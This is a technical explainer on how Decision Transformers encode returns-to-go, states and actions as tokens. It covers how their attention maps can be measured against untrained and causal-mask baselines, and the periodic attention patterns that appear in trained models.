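# What Decision Transformers attend to: attention over returns-to-go, states and actions

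## How a Decision Transformer turns a trajectory into actions

A Decision Transformer is a neural network that chooses actions for an agent, such as a simulated robot or the player of a video game. Its input is the agent's recent history and a number for how much reward the agent should still collect, and its output is the next action. In *Decision Transformer*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) trained the architecture of the language model GPT-2 on recorded episodes of behaviour instead of text. That architecture, the transformer, moves information between the parts of its input by attention, which computes for each part how much to take from every earlier part. Researchers have printed these amounts as tables to find out which parts of the history the model uses. Reading such a table requires knowing what the input looks like and where in the network the action comes out.

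### Learning from recorded trajectories

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts to earn reward. At each timestep $t$ it receives a state $s_t$ (for a robot, its joint angles and speeds), takes an action $a_t$ and gets a reward $r_t$, a single number. An episode is one run from start to finish, a trajectory is the record of that run, and the return is the sum of its rewards. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Most methods improve a policy by letting it act and measuring the result. *D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020) describes offline reinforcement learning, in which the learner instead has only a fixed dataset that another policy produced.

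The simplest use of such a dataset is behaviour cloning: a network learns to output the recorded action for each recorded state. It copies the bad episodes along with the good ones. Chen and colleagues kept the copying and added a label to every timestep, the return-to-go, which is the sum of rewards from that timestep to the end of the episode:

$$R_t = \sum_{t'=t}^{T} r_{t'}$$

For an episode of four steps with rewards 2, 0, 1 and 3 the labels come out as follows.

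| Timestep | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Return-to-go | 6 | 4 | 4 | 3 |

During training, the return-to-go is known in hindsight because the episode is over and its rewards are recorded. The network learns, for example, which action the agent took in a given state when 6 more points of reward followed. At test time, a person chooses the return-to-go, and the network outputs the kind of action that accompanied similar values in the data. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likens the desired return to a command.

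Each return-to-go equals the previous one minus the reward received between them, so the difference between neighbouring returns-to-go is that reward, as in $R_1 - R_2 = 2$. The model never receives past rewards as a separate input, but they can be computed from the full sequence of returns-to-go.

How much history a policy needs depends on the task. A task has the Markov property when the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. For a thrown ball, position and velocity together form a Markov state, but a single photograph doesn't because it leaves out the velocity. In a task with this property, an agent that knows the current state cannot act better by remembering earlier ones. The simulated walking and running tasks used in much of this literature have the Markov property. *When Should We Prefer Decision Transformers for Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Bhargava,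 Chitnis and colleagues, 2023) describes them as deterministic and fully observed.

History may still be useful to a Decision Transformer in these tasks. The Markov property means that the best action can be chosen from the current state alone, but the model is trained to predict the recorded action, which can also depend on the past. Fu and colleagues generated their maze data with controllers that keep track of the waypoints they have already passed, so the current position alone does not determine a controller's next action. A dataset can also mix several policies, in which case the last few actions help identify which policy produced them. Chen and colleagues suggested that this might explain why the normalised score on the Atari game Breakout rose from about 74 with one timestep of context to about 268 with thirty, even though each state already contained four successive frames.

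### From numbers to tokens

The model's input is a sequence of tokens, where a token is one vector. Every timestep supplies three, in a fixed order:

$$(R_1, s_1, a_1, R_2, s_2, a_2, \ldots)$$

A return is one number, a state may be eleven or seventeen, and an action a handful, so each type of token has its own learned linear map (its embedding) that turns the raw numbers into a vector of the common width. The model then adds a learned vector $e_t$ for the timestep:

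$$x^R_t = W_R R_t + b_R + e_t, \qquad x^s_t = W_s s_t + b_s + e_t, \qquad x^a_t = W_a a_t + b_a + e_t$$

A normalisation step puts the results on a similar scale before they enter the transformer. Lorenc and Neruda (2025), in *Utilizing Evolution Strategies to Train Transformers in Reinforcement Learning*, identify the shared $e_t$ as an important difference from the usual transformer, which gives every token its own position vector. Because they share $e_t$, the return and state tokens within one timestep differ only in what their separate embeddings contribute. The index $t$ counts from the start of the episode, not from the start of the history the model currently has. Chen and colleagues' Atari code instead gives each token its own position vector and uses a single timestep vector for the entire window.

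The order of the three tokens is a convention, but, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* points out, the prediction of an action must not have access to future rewards, states or actions. Putting the return and the state first is practical because everything the action should depend on then comes before it in the sequence.

### Attention, heads and layers

Each token position has a running vector, called the residual stream, which starts as the embedding above. Each layer adds an attention update to this vector, then passes the result through a small feed-forward network and adds that output too. The feed-forward network processes each position separately, so attention is the only operation in the model that carries information from one position to another.

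The unit that computes attention is a head. It has three learned matrices, and from the normalised residual vector $h_i$ at each position it forms a query $q_i = W_Q h_i$, a key $k_i = W_K h_i$ and a value $v_i = W_V h_i$. The query at position $i$ and the key at position $j$ together determine how strongly $i$ draws on $j$, and the value is what $i$ receives. With $d$ for the length of the query and key vectors, the attention weight and the head's output are

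$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp\left(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d}\right)}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp\left(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d}\right)} \quad (j \le i), \qquad o_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, v_j$$

The fraction is a softmax, which turns any list of scores into positive weights that sum to 1. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Because the total is always 1, a head assigns the same total weight even when no earlier token holds anything useful.

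Both sums stop at position $i$. This restriction is the causal mask, and the code imposes it by setting the score of every later position to minus infinity before the softmax. Because of the mask, the prediction at each timestep uses only what came before the action, so one pass over twenty consecutive recorded timesteps gives twenty training examples. Training reduces the error between predicted and recorded actions, measured by squared difference for continuous movements and by cross-entropy for a choice among buttons.

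The weights $A_{ij}$ for all pairs of positions form the head's attention map. Each row corresponds to a token that receives information, and each column to a token it draws on. All entries above the diagonal are zero. A layer may run several heads in parallel, each with its own matrices and attention map. Another matrix combines their outputs into one vector, which is added to the residual stream.

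For locomotion, Chen and colleagues used a small model with vectors of width 128 and three layers of one head each, which gives three attention maps. The context length $K$, the number of most recent timesteps in the input, was 20. Nineteen complete timesteps give 57 tokens, and the current return and state bring the total to 59 before the action. Their Atari model had six layers of eight heads, which gives 48 maps, and usually a context of 30 timesteps, or 89 tokens before the action. Counts of $3K$ tokens, like the one in *Decision Titan* (2026), include a slot for the current action. The locomotion code fills that slot with zeros, and the causal mask stops it from affecting the prediction.

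### Two routes to the action

After the last layer, a linear map turns the residual vector at the state token into an action. Chen and colleagues' released code works this way. PyTorch's *decision transformer* module, a later implementation in a widely used software library, arranges the tokens the same way and includes a comment that actions are predicted from states. Published descriptions are less clear. The pseudocode in the 2021 paper labels the vector's position as the action position, and Lorenc and Neruda describe decoding the last output, after a sequence that ends in a placeholder for the action. Training a network to predict from the action position would fail because the token there contains the recorded action, which the network could copy to score perfectly.

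Predicting the action from the last state token determines how each piece of information can reach the action. The residual stream at that token begins with $W_s s_t + b_s + e_t$, so the current state and the timestep number are present before any attention, and the feed-forward networks can work on them directly. If every attention head output zeros, the remaining network could still map states to actions, which would amount to behaviour cloning with the timestep as an extra input. The return-to-go is one token earlier, and it affects the action only if a head at the state position attends to a position that carries it. Earlier states, actions and returns also depend on attention to reach the action.

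A low attention weight on the current state token is weak evidence that the state does not matter, because the state can affect the predicted action without attention. The return can affect it only through attention, so it would have no influence if the weight were zero along every path from its token to the last state token.

Information can pass from one token to another through intermediate tokens. In the first layer, the token for $R_t$ can gather information from any earlier token. In the second, the token for $s_t$ can attend to $R_t$ and receive some of that history along with the return. With three layers, a large weight in a late attention map points to a position whose vector may already contain information from many other positions. The position for $R_t$ can never receive information from the current state, $s_t$, which comes later in the sequence.

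Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer*, asked how much of this traffic is necessary. Their derivation starts from the subtraction shown earlier. Knowing all the returns in the window is the same as knowing the latest one plus the rewards in between:

$$\{R_{t-K+1}, \ldots, R_t\} \;\Longleftrightarrow\; \{R_t\} \cup \{r_{t-K+1}, \ldots, r_{t-1}\}$$

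Those rewards lie in the past. In the standard theory of partly observed tasks, an agent infers the hidden state of the world from its observations and actions, and past rewards add nothing to that inference. This leaves $R_t$ as the only useful return. If the task is also Markov, the older states and actions are unnecessary too, and attention only has to retrieve the contents of the neighbouring token.

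The argument has limits, some of which Wang and colleagues acknowledge. In tasks outside the standard theory, a reward may contain information that the observations lack. Even in tasks the theory covers, rewards can help a network learn to distinguish states that look nearly alike but yield very different rewards. The derivation also concerns what an optimal decision requires, so it doesn't rule out using history to identify which recorded policy was acting. It still provides a baseline for Markov tasks, where attention to anything beyond the latest return needs an explanation. One possible explanation is that this attention has no effect on the action.

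### Running the model

At test time there are no future rewards to add up, so a person chooses the first return-to-go. If the target is 6, the input at the first timestep is just $(R_1 = 6, s_1)$, and the model outputs $a_1$. Suppose the environment then gives a reward of 2 and a new state, $s_2$. The program around the model subtracts the reward, sets $R_2 = 4$, and appends $a_1$, $R_2$ and $s_2$ to the sequence. Had the reward been 0, $R_2$ would have stayed at 6, with one step fewer in which to earn it. The return token thus holds the part of the target still to be earned, and nothing in this loop ensures that the agent can still earn it. *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (2026) describes a common practice of starting above the highest return theoretically possible, to push the model towards its best behaviour. Chen and colleagues set their locomotion targets at or below expert level, for example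 3,600 for the Hopper task, and divided them by 1,000, so the first return token for Hopper was 3.6.

Once the history is longer than $K$ timesteps, the program passes only the latest $K$ to the model. Locomotion episodes last up to 1,000 steps, and with $K = 20$ the first state and the original return request fall out of the input at step 21. After that, the request is reflected only in the later return tokens, which hold the original request minus the reward collected so far. Early in an episode, the locomotion code fills the missing timesteps with zeros and masks them, so at the first step the state token can attend only to the return token and itself. An attention map averaged over whole episodes mixes these padded early contexts with later ones that no longer include the start of the episode.

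### The test tasks, and where the 2021 model stands

The experiments on attention use a small set of tasks. Most come from D4RL, Fu and colleagues' collection of recorded datasets with matching simulators.

| Task | What the agent controls | What earns reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | a one-legged body | moving forward without falling |
| Walker2d | a two-legged body | walking forward without falling |
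| HalfCheetah | a flat, two-legged running body | running forward fast |
| AntMaze | a four-legged robot with eight joints, in a maze | 1 for reaching the goal, otherwise 0 |
| PointMaze | a point that accelerates through a maze | reaching, or being near, a fixed goal |
| Atari | video games such as Breakout and Pong, from screen images | points in the game |
| Key-to-Door | a figure that passes through three rooms | reaching the door in the last room, if it picked up the key in the first |

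PointMaze appears in D4RL under the name Maze2D. *Reinforcement Learning Gradients as Vitamin for Online Finetuning Decision Transformers* (2024) specifies its state as four numbers, which give a position and a velocity, and its action as two numbers. Some later models receive a goal instead of a return in the mazes. Key-to-Door differs from the other tasks because its reward depends on a much earlier event. Chen and colleagues found that attention in this task concentrated on the key and the door.

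The locomotion datasets come in grades. "Medium" data is a million steps from a policy whose training stopped partway, "medium-replay" is everything that policy experienced up to that point, and "medium-expert" mixes medium and expert data in equal parts. Results on D4RL use a normalised score, which *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) spells out:

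$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{average return} - \text{random policy's return}}{\text{expert's return} - \text{random policy's return}}$$

A random policy gets 0 and an expert 100, and a policy that outdoes the reference expert can score above 100.

By this measure, the 2021 Decision Transformer has been surpassed by later methods in the family it started. On Hopper with medium data, Wang and colleagues report 68.3 for the original and 99.4 for their own version, which takes the returns out of the token sequence and brings in only the latest one at the end. On HalfCheetah with medium data, the same change adds half a point. Methods outside the family are also competitive. Bhargava and colleagues compared the Decision Transformer with conservative Q-learning, which learns cautious estimates of how much reward each action will lead to. With ordinary rewards, Q-learning averaged 83.6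 across the locomotion datasets and the Decision Transformer averaged 77.5. When they moved each episode's whole reward to its last step, Q-learning fell to 40.8, while the Decision Transformer fell only to 76.6.

Later work has challenged that apparent advantage. In *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Omori, Dong and Ross (2025) kept only the top tenth of the locomotion episodes by return and trained plain behaviour cloning on them, using a feed-forward network with no attention or history. With the same end-of-episode rewards, it beat the Decision Transformer on seven of nine datasets. The averages, 78.2 for behaviour cloning and 75.4 for the Decision Transformer, are close given how much the runs varied, but the simpler network had about half the parameters and trained in a third of the time. Omori and colleagues argue that in a Markov task,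 a Decision Transformer without returns should learn a policy similar to that of behaviour cloning, and that when reward comes only at the end, including the returns only marks which episodes were good.

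## Measuring attention, and what it looks like before training

If behaviour cloning without history can match a Decision Transformer on locomotion data, the transformer's attention may contribute little there, and an attention map seems a direct way to check. With 59 tokens, one head has 1,770 weights on and below the diagonal, so researchers usually reduce the map to a few numbers or print it as a picture. The result depends on which rows they include and how they set the colours. An untrained model also produces a map, which has its own typical values because each row must sum to 1. A trained model's map is hard to interpret without comparing it to those values.

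### Reducing a map to a few numbers

The action comes out at the current state token, so that token's row matters most. *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer* (2024), for example, takes this row from the first layer and compares how much of it goes to each type of token. If the current state is token $n$, its weights are $A_{n1}, \ldots, A_{nn}$, and the share of the returns is

$$S_R = \sum_{j \,\in\, \text{returns}} A_{nj}$$

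with matching sums $S_s$ and $S_a$ for states and actions. Grouping the same weights by timestep gives the weight by distance back in time. For $k \ge 1$, the step $k$ timesteps ago receives

$$D_k = A_{n,R_{t-k}} + A_{n,s_{t-k}} + A_{n,a_{t-k}}$$

The current step, $k = 0$, has only two tokens, because its action does not exist yet.

The monograph *Attention Mechanisms in Neural Networks* (2026) describes attention weights as a probability distribution over positions. The spread of such a distribution has a standard measure, the entropy:

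$$H = -\sum_{j} A_{nj} \ln A_{nj}$$

The exponential of the entropy, $e^H$, is easier to interpret because it gives an effective number of tokens. It is 59 when a head spreads its weight evenly over 59 tokens, and 1 when the head puts all its weight on one token. A head that puts half its weight on one token and divides the rest evenly among the other 58 has an effective number of about 15.

A column of the map shows how much weight one token receives from each token that can attend to it. Its average over the $n$ rows is

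$$C_j = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} A_{ij}$$

Chen and colleagues did something similar for the Key-to-Door task, in a figure that overlays the attention weights from all timesteps of an episode.

Erel, Dünkel and colleagues (2025), in *Attention (as Discrete-Time Markov) Chains*, connect the row and column measures by treating an attention map as a random walk between tokens, with each row holding the probabilities of the next step. One step from a chosen token gives that token's row, and one step from a token picked at random gives the column averages. They recommend taking several steps to include indirect attention, and get better image segmentation by doing so. Their method suits image models, in which tokens attend in both directions. In a causal map, the first token can attend only to itself, so a walk that reaches it never leaves, and after enough steps every walk ends there regardless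 of what the model has learned.

### What averages hide

Averaging over heads can produce a pattern that no single head has. If one head puts 90% of its weight on the current return and another puts 90% on the previous action, their average shows about 45% on each. Erel and colleagues add that some heads in large models carry little information, so a plain average may dilute the signal from the rest. These problems don't arise in the locomotion Decision Transformer, which has one head per layer, but they can in the Atari model, which has eight.

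Averaging attention over episodes preserves patterns tied to position but blurs those tied to events. Suppose a head puts 60% of its weight on the moment when the agent picked up a key. The pickup is at a different distance in each episode, so averaging by distance spreads that 60% over many steps. Aligning the episodes at the pickup before averaging would recover the 60%.

The partly filled windows at the start of an episode distort average attention most when episodes are short. When attention is spread evenly, each visible token gets 50% of it at the first timestep and 7% at the fifth. If a Hopper agent falls after 30 steps, 19 of its 30 rows come from partly filled windows.

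Chen and colleagues' locomotion code returns the attention weights after dropout, a training technique that sets some weights to zero at random and scales up the rest to compensate. At the usual dropout rate of 0.1, a map saved in training mode has about a tenth of its weights set to zero, and its rows no longer sum exactly to 1. Saving the map in evaluation mode avoids this error because dropout is turned off.

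### The map of an untrained model

Before training, the query and key matrices contain random numbers. Chen and colleagues' locomotion code draws them from a normal distribution with mean zero and a standard deviation taken from the GPT-2 configuration, normally 0.02. Their Atari code hard-codes 0.02. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* lists the same default for its version of the model, which also has a width of 128.

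These values determine how much the attention scores can differ. Let $m$ be the width and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the weights. After normalisation the entries of a token's vector have a typical size of 1. Each entry of its query is a sum of $m$ such entries times random weights, so its variance is $m\sigma^2$, and the same goes for keys. The dot product of a query and a key adds up $d$ products, each with standard deviation $m\sigma^2$, which gives $\sqrt{d}\, m\sigma^2$ in total. The softmax formula then divides by $\sqrt{d}$:

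$$\text{standard deviation of a score} = m\sigma^2 = 128 \times 0.02^2 \approx 0.05$$

The head size $d$ cancels, so splitting the same width among more heads changes nothing. A score one standard deviation above average multiplies the weight by $e^{0.05}$, or about 1.05. With 59 tokens, this raises a weight from 1.7% to 1.8%, and about 95% of the weights in the row fall between 1.5% and 1.9%. The effective number of tokens is 58.9 out of 59. A dropout rate of 10% spreads the weights about six times as much as these initial scores do.

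Attention is nearly uniform partly because the model is small. If the initial weights had the same standard deviation of 0.02 but the model were 768 wide, like the smallest GPT-2, the attention scores would vary by about 0.3 and individual attention weights by roughly a third. PyTorch's default initial weights would have a similar effect at width 128. In both cases a single untrained attention map would look blotchy, but the average over many random initializations would still be uniform, because the initialization favours no position over another.

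For the small model, the baseline is therefore close to $1/i$ for every token visible in row $i$. The last row has 20 returns, 20 states and 19 actions, so each earlier timestep gets 5.1% of the attention and the current one, which lacks an action token, gets 3.4%. Averaging over all rows of the same map gives different numbers.

| Uniform attention, 59 tokens | Last row only | Average over all rows |
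|---|---|---|
| All returns | 33.9% | 36.5% |
| All states | 33.9% | 33.0% |
| All actions | 32.2% | 30.6% |
| First token in the window | 1.7% | 7.9% |
| Last token in the window | 1.7% | 0.03% |
| The reading token and the two before it | 5.1% | 19.5% |

The differences between the columns come entirely from the causal mask. The first token appears in every row, with weight 1 in the first, 1/2 in the second and so on, for a column average of

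$$C_1 = \frac{1}{59}\left(1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \cdots + \frac{1}{59}\right) = \frac{4.66}{59} \approx 7.9\%$$

The last token appears in only one of the 59 rows, with weight 1/59. If a model spread its attention evenly within each row, a column average would show the first token receiving 275 times as much attention as the last. Returns would also receive more attention than actions, because they come first in each timestep, so the short early rows contain more returns than actions.

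The last line of the table gives a baseline for a common way of judging trained maps. Wang and colleagues argue that in Markov tasks such as Hopper, attention should ideally concentrate near the main diagonal, on adjacent timesteps. Averaged over the whole map, uniform attention already puts almost a fifth of its weight there, because the early rows have few other positions available. In the row that produces the final action, the share is only 5.1%.

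### What the mask does across several layers

In a model with two layers of uniform attention and no residual stream, the column average also equals how much of each token reaches the last position. In the second layer, the last token gives every position a weight of 1/59. Each of those positions has already averaged the tokens before it, so early tokens are part of nearly all the averages.

Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, works out this effect for any number of layers. The paper looks for the origin of a known weakness of language models, which retrieve facts from the start and end of a long text better than from the middle. Its measure is the influence of a token, meaning how strongly a small change in that input alters the final vector at the last position. With $M$ for the matrix of uniform causal weights, $M_{ij} = 1/i$, influence after $H$ layers follows the last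 row of $M^H$. In a long sequence, the influence of a token at relative position $x$ (from 0 at the start to 1 at the end) is

$$\rho_H(x) = \frac{1}{(H-1)!}\left(\ln\frac{1}{x}\right)^{H-1}$$

For one layer this equals 1 everywhere, so no position has an advantage. With two or more layers, it grows without limit towards the start of the sequence. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) had reached the same qualitative conclusion by treating attention as a network in which early tokens lie on more paths to the output.

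The residual stream counteracts this by giving the last token a direct route to the output. Chowdhury represents a layer as the mixture $N = (1-\alpha)I + \alpha M$, where $I$ leaves every token unchanged and $\alpha$ is the proportion that comes from attention. In this model, influence peaks at the beginning and end of the sequence and is low in the middle. In an untrained Qwen2 language model with 24 layers and 2,048 tokens, the rank correlation between measured and predicted influence was 0.99, and removing the position encoding made almost no difference. Untrained GPT-2 models showed the same pattern.

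The formula gives a much more lopsided result for the locomotion Decision Transformer. With weights of 0.02 and width 128, an attention update is only about 5% as large as the vector it is added to, so $\alpha$ is about 0.05. The table compares this value with two other assumptions for three layers and 59 tokens.

| Influence on the last position | No residual stream ($\alpha = 1$) | Equal mixture ($\alpha = 0.5$) | Estimated mixture ($\alpha \approx 0.05$) |
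|---|---|---|---|
| First token in the window | 19.8% | 6.1% | 0.28% |
| Token 30, in the middle | 0.4% | 1.1% | 0.23% |
| Current state token | 0.0005% | 13.1% | 86.3% |

In the last column, the first token's advantage over the middle tokens has nearly vanished. The untrained model is close to a random function of the current state and the timestep number, and everything else contributes only slightly. Related 24-layer models have a strong bias towards the start of the sequence because they apply the averaging many more times.

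The table includes the equal mixture because it is a common shortcut for tracing attention through several layers. Researchers multiply the layers' attention maps together, often after averaging each with the identity matrix to represent the residual stream. For this untrained model, the shortcut overstates the first token's influence about twentyfold. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026) found a similar weakness in trained language models. Across 30 combinations of model and dataset, an adaptive mixture reduced the gap between predicted and measured influence by about 85%, compared with either a fixed mixture or no residual stream.

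### Stripes before training

An untrained map is nearly uniform, yet it can show faint stripes three tokens apart. The reason lies in how scores depend on the token being read. The score that row $i$ gives to token $j$ can be rearranged as

$$\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}} = g_i \cdot h_j, \qquad g_i = \frac{W_K^{\top} W_Q h_i}{\sqrt{d}}$$

where $g_i$ is the same for every $j$ in the row. Two tokens with similar vectors $h_j$ therefore get similar scores, whatever random numbers the matrices contain. Tokens of one type pass through the same embedding, and this gives their vectors a common part.

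In the locomotion model, return tokens resemble one another far more than state or action tokens do. Chen and colleagues' code leaves the embeddings at PyTorch's default initial values, which are much larger than 0.02. The entries of $W_R$ and $b_R$ lie anywhere between −1 and 1, and those of the timestep vector $e_t$ follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. With a Hopper target of 3.6, the return falls by only about 0.07 over a window of 20 steps, so all 20 return tokens contain nearly the same vector $W_R R_t + b_R$ and differ almost only in $e_t$. The cosine similarity between two of them is about 0.82, where 1 would mean identical directions. Late in a successful episode, when little return remains, it drops to about 0.25 and the stripes should fade.

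Return tokens therefore tend to have attention weights that are all higher or all lower than those of the other tokens in the row. If their shared score is 0.05 higher than the others', each return token gets 1.75% of the attention and every other token gets 1.67%. The effect should be clearer in the Atari code, because the position vectors start at zero and the return passes through a function that levels off at −1 and 1. With a target of 90 for Breakout, almost every entry of a return token is at one of these limits, so the return tokens in a window are practically identical.

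The return, state and action tokens of one timestep share a timestep vector, so their scores tend to move together and appear as blocks three tokens wide. Return tokens also form similar queries, so their rows repeat the same pattern, while the rows of state tokens vary more. The return columns form stripes that may be lighter or darker than their neighbours, depending on the random seed.

Whether small differences in attention are visible in a plot depends on the colour scale. On a scale from 0 to 1, the difference between 1.67% and 1.75% is invisible. Plotting software usually fits the scale to the smallest and largest values plotted. In a full attention map the largest value is 1, because the first token can only attend to itself, so the lower rows look uniformly dark. Plotting a single row, cutting off the top of the scale or using a logarithmic scale brings out detail in those rows,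 but also turns a relative difference of 5% into bands of strongly contrasting colour. A colour bar with numbers lets readers tell such bands from a real preference.

### Random and pretrained weights compared

In *DecisionLLM*, Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2026) directly compared random and pretrained attention. Their model replaces the small transformer with a Qwen2.5 language model, which receives a text description of the task along with embedded returns, states and actions. To see how pretraining on text had shaped attention, they fed a meaningless string of letters and symbols to a randomly initialised model and to the pretrained one, and averaged the first layer's attention maps over all heads.

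The random model's attention was diffuse, with no visible structure, consistent with the uniform baseline. The pretrained model attended mostly to the last token and slightly to a few earlier ones. Since the string was meaningless, this focus on recent input must come from the weights. Lv and colleagues consider it useful for control. In D4RL's Maze2D task, their 3-billion-parameter model reached higher returns and trained more steadily when it started from pretrained weights than from random ones.

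The maps support the first half of that argument better than the second. The training comparison changed every weight in the network at once, so the gain could come from the feed-forward layers as easily as from attention to recent tokens. The string also contained no returns, states or actions, so the random map could not have shown stripes by token type. Because the maps are averages over heads, they don't show whether all heads prefer the last token or only a few do so strongly.

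Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Markov Heads in Pretrained Language Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, made a related comparison with trajectories as input. They showed attention maps from early and late in training on Hopper for an ordinary Decision Transformer and for one that started from GPT-2's weights. The GPT-2 version's maps resembled those of a well-trained Decision Transformer almost from the start. They attribute this to a few "Markov heads", whose matrices make each token attend mostly to itself. Random query and key matrices don't have this tendency because they are drawn independently, so a token's score with itself is zero on average, the same as with any other token.

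### When a pattern counts as learned

A trained attention map needs a baseline computed the same way. A return share of 36% is above the uniform 33.9% if it comes from the last row, but slightly below what the mask alone produces if it is an average over all rows. Dividing each weight by $1/i$, the uniform weight in row $i$, before averaging corrects for this, because uniform attention then scores 1 in every row and column. The equivalent correction for entropy is to divide the effective number of tokens by the number visible.

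The departure also has to be larger than random initialisation can produce. Shared embeddings alone move the untrained return share by about one percentage point in either direction from seed to seed. Running several untrained copies of the model on the same trajectories shows the range that initialisation produces, including the effect of any stripes. A learned preference for returns should fall well outside this range and have the same direction in models trained from different seeds.

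The appropriate baseline for a model that starts from language weights is the same pretrained model before fine-tuning, not a randomly initialised one. The attention maps from Lv and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues show a preference for recent tokens before any training on trajectories, so finding the same preference after fine-tuning is not evidence that it came from training on the control task.

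Saving attention maps throughout training can show changes that a comparison of the first and last maps would miss. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) did this for a one-layer, one-head transformer that learned to find paths through a graph. Under Q-learning, the average attention weight on the target node rose throughout training and ended above 95%. Under supervised training, which is also how a Decision Transformer learns, that weight peaked quickly and then declined, but remained the largest.

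Near-uniform attention after training is harder to interpret. *Multi-Objective Decision Transformers for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes an ordinary Decision Transformer's attention on Walker2d as uniform, but an untrained model's attention looks the same. Training may still have changed the value matrices, which determine what each token passes on. When the return barely changes within a window, uniform attention delivers about a third of the signal that full attention to the current return would, and larger weights in the value matrix can compensate.

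## Attention that repeats from one timestep to the next, by layer and head

The attention map of a trained Decision Transformer can have stripes, which are columns that stand out from their neighbours at regular intervals. They come from periodic lookback, which is attention that rises or falls every third token because it depends on whether a token is a return, a state or an action. Untrained models also have faint stripes, but training can make them much stronger and give each layer or head its own pattern.

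### Four terms in one score

In the locomotion model, each input vector is a sum of two parts. One part, $c_i$, comes from the embedding of the return, state or action and holds the token's type and content. The other is the timestep vector $e_{t(i)}$, where $t(i)$ is the timestep of token $i$. The score that token $i$ gives to token $j$ in the first layer therefore multiplies out into four terms. With $G = W_Q^{\top} W_K / \sqrt{d}$,

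$$\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}} = c_i^{\top} G\, c_j + e_{t(i)}^{\top} G\, c_j + c_i^{\top} G\, e_{t(j)} + e_{t(i)}^{\top} G\, e_{t(j)}$$

*Rethinking Positional Encoding in Language Pre-training* (2020) uses the same expansion to separate the effects of words from those of positions in language models. Each word in those models has its own position vector, whereas the three tokens of a timestep in the locomotion model share one, so each term of the expansion produces a distinct visual pattern.

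| Term | What it compares | Pattern along a row of the map |
|---|---|---|
| $c_i^{\top} G\, c_j$ | content with content | stripes every three tokens, which can differ between return, state and action rows |
| $e_{t(i)}^{\top} G\, c_j$ | the reading token's timestep with content | stripes every three tokens, which can strengthen or fade during an episode |
| $c_i^{\top} G\, e_{t(j)}$ | content with the timestep being read | blocks three tokens wide at certain timesteps |
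| $e_{t(i)}^{\top} G\, e_{t(j)}$ | timestep with timestep | blocks three tokens wide, possibly at a fixed distance back |

The stripes come from the terms that contain $c_j$, because the part of $c_j$ that tokens of one type share recurs every third token. The rest of $c_j$ varies with the particular state or action and can make a single column stand out. The terms that contain $e_{t(j)}$ add the same amount to the scores of all three tokens in a timestep, so they make attention depend on time but cannot distinguish states from returns.

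The split is approximate because normalisation rescales each vector by its own size before the multiplication. It also applies only to the first layer, since the vectors in later layers include what earlier layers added. In Chen and colleagues' Atari code, where each token has its own position vector, the position terms could also produce stripes.

A small difference in score is enough to produce clear stripes. Suppose that the 20 state tokens in a window of 59 score 1 higher than the other 39. The softmax multiplies their weights by $e \approx 2.72$, and together they receive

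$$\frac{20e}{20e + 39} = \frac{54.4}{93.4} \approx 58\%$$

of the attention, compared with 34% when attention is uniform. Each state token gets 2.9% and each of the others 1.1%. The effective number of tokens is still 52 out of 59, so a head can have obvious stripes and yet be almost as diffuse as an untrained one. A gap of 1 is about 20 times the typical spread of scores in the untrained locomotion model, which makes it very unlikely to come from initialisation.

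A head can have a recency bias and periodic lookback at the same time, because their contributions to the attention scores add and their effects on the weights multiply. If every token's score in this example also drops by 0.1 for each timestep of distance, the oldest state gets 15% as much weight as the newest, but the states together still receive 59% of the attention.

*Mental Accounts for Actions* (2025) makes attention depend on token type by adding a bias to the scores of action tokens only, before the softmax. If the scores were otherwise equal, a bias of 1 on all 19 action tokens would raise their share of attention from 32% to 56%.

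Some Decision Transformers have no timestep vectors, so their attention compares only content with content. *Multi-Objective Decision Transformers for Offline Reinforcement Learning* reports better results without these vectors. Such a model can still get some information about time from the returns-to-go, which fall as the agent collects reward. In language, by contrast, *Rethinking Positional Encoding in Language Pre-training* found no strong correlation between words and their absolute positions.

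### Stripes in models trained on Hopper

Janner, Li and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning as One Big Sequence Modeling Problem*, found periodic attention in a related model, the Trajectory Transformer. This model predicts states and rewards as well as actions, and a search procedure uses the predictions to choose actions that lead to high reward. Each dimension of the state and the action is a separate token, rounded to one of 100 values. Hopper has 11 state dimensions and 3 action dimensions, so one timestep with its reward takes 15 tokens, or 16 when the return-to-go is included. A pattern that recurs once per timestep therefore has a period of 15 or 16 tokens, compared with three in the Decision Transformer.

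Janner and colleagues show maps from one head in the first layer and one in the third, and describe two patterns. In one, states and actions depend mostly on the transition immediately before them. In the other, which looks striped, each state dimension depends most on the same dimension at several earlier timesteps, so the token for a joint's angle draws on earlier angles of that joint. Actions there depend more on earlier actions than on earlier states.

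The expansion suggests how a head could learn the striped pattern. The Trajectory Transformer has separate embeddings for each dimension, so comparing content with content can match a query from one dimension to keys from the same dimension. Attention to the preceding transition depends instead on distance, which comparing positions can provide.

The reliance on earlier actions surprised Janner and colleagues, because behaviour cloning normally predicts an action from states alone. They compare it to the smoothing that some planning algorithms apply to sequences of actions. The model may also rely on earlier actions because they help identify which policy produced a recording.

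In another experiment, with a simulated humanoid instead of Hopper, they trained a version of the model that could attend to no more than one timestep in the past. It predicted future states about as well as the full model when the state was fully visible. The longer history helped more when they hid each dimension of every state with a probability of one half. If the same holds for Hopper, whose state is also fully visible, the striped head may add little to the model's accuracy.

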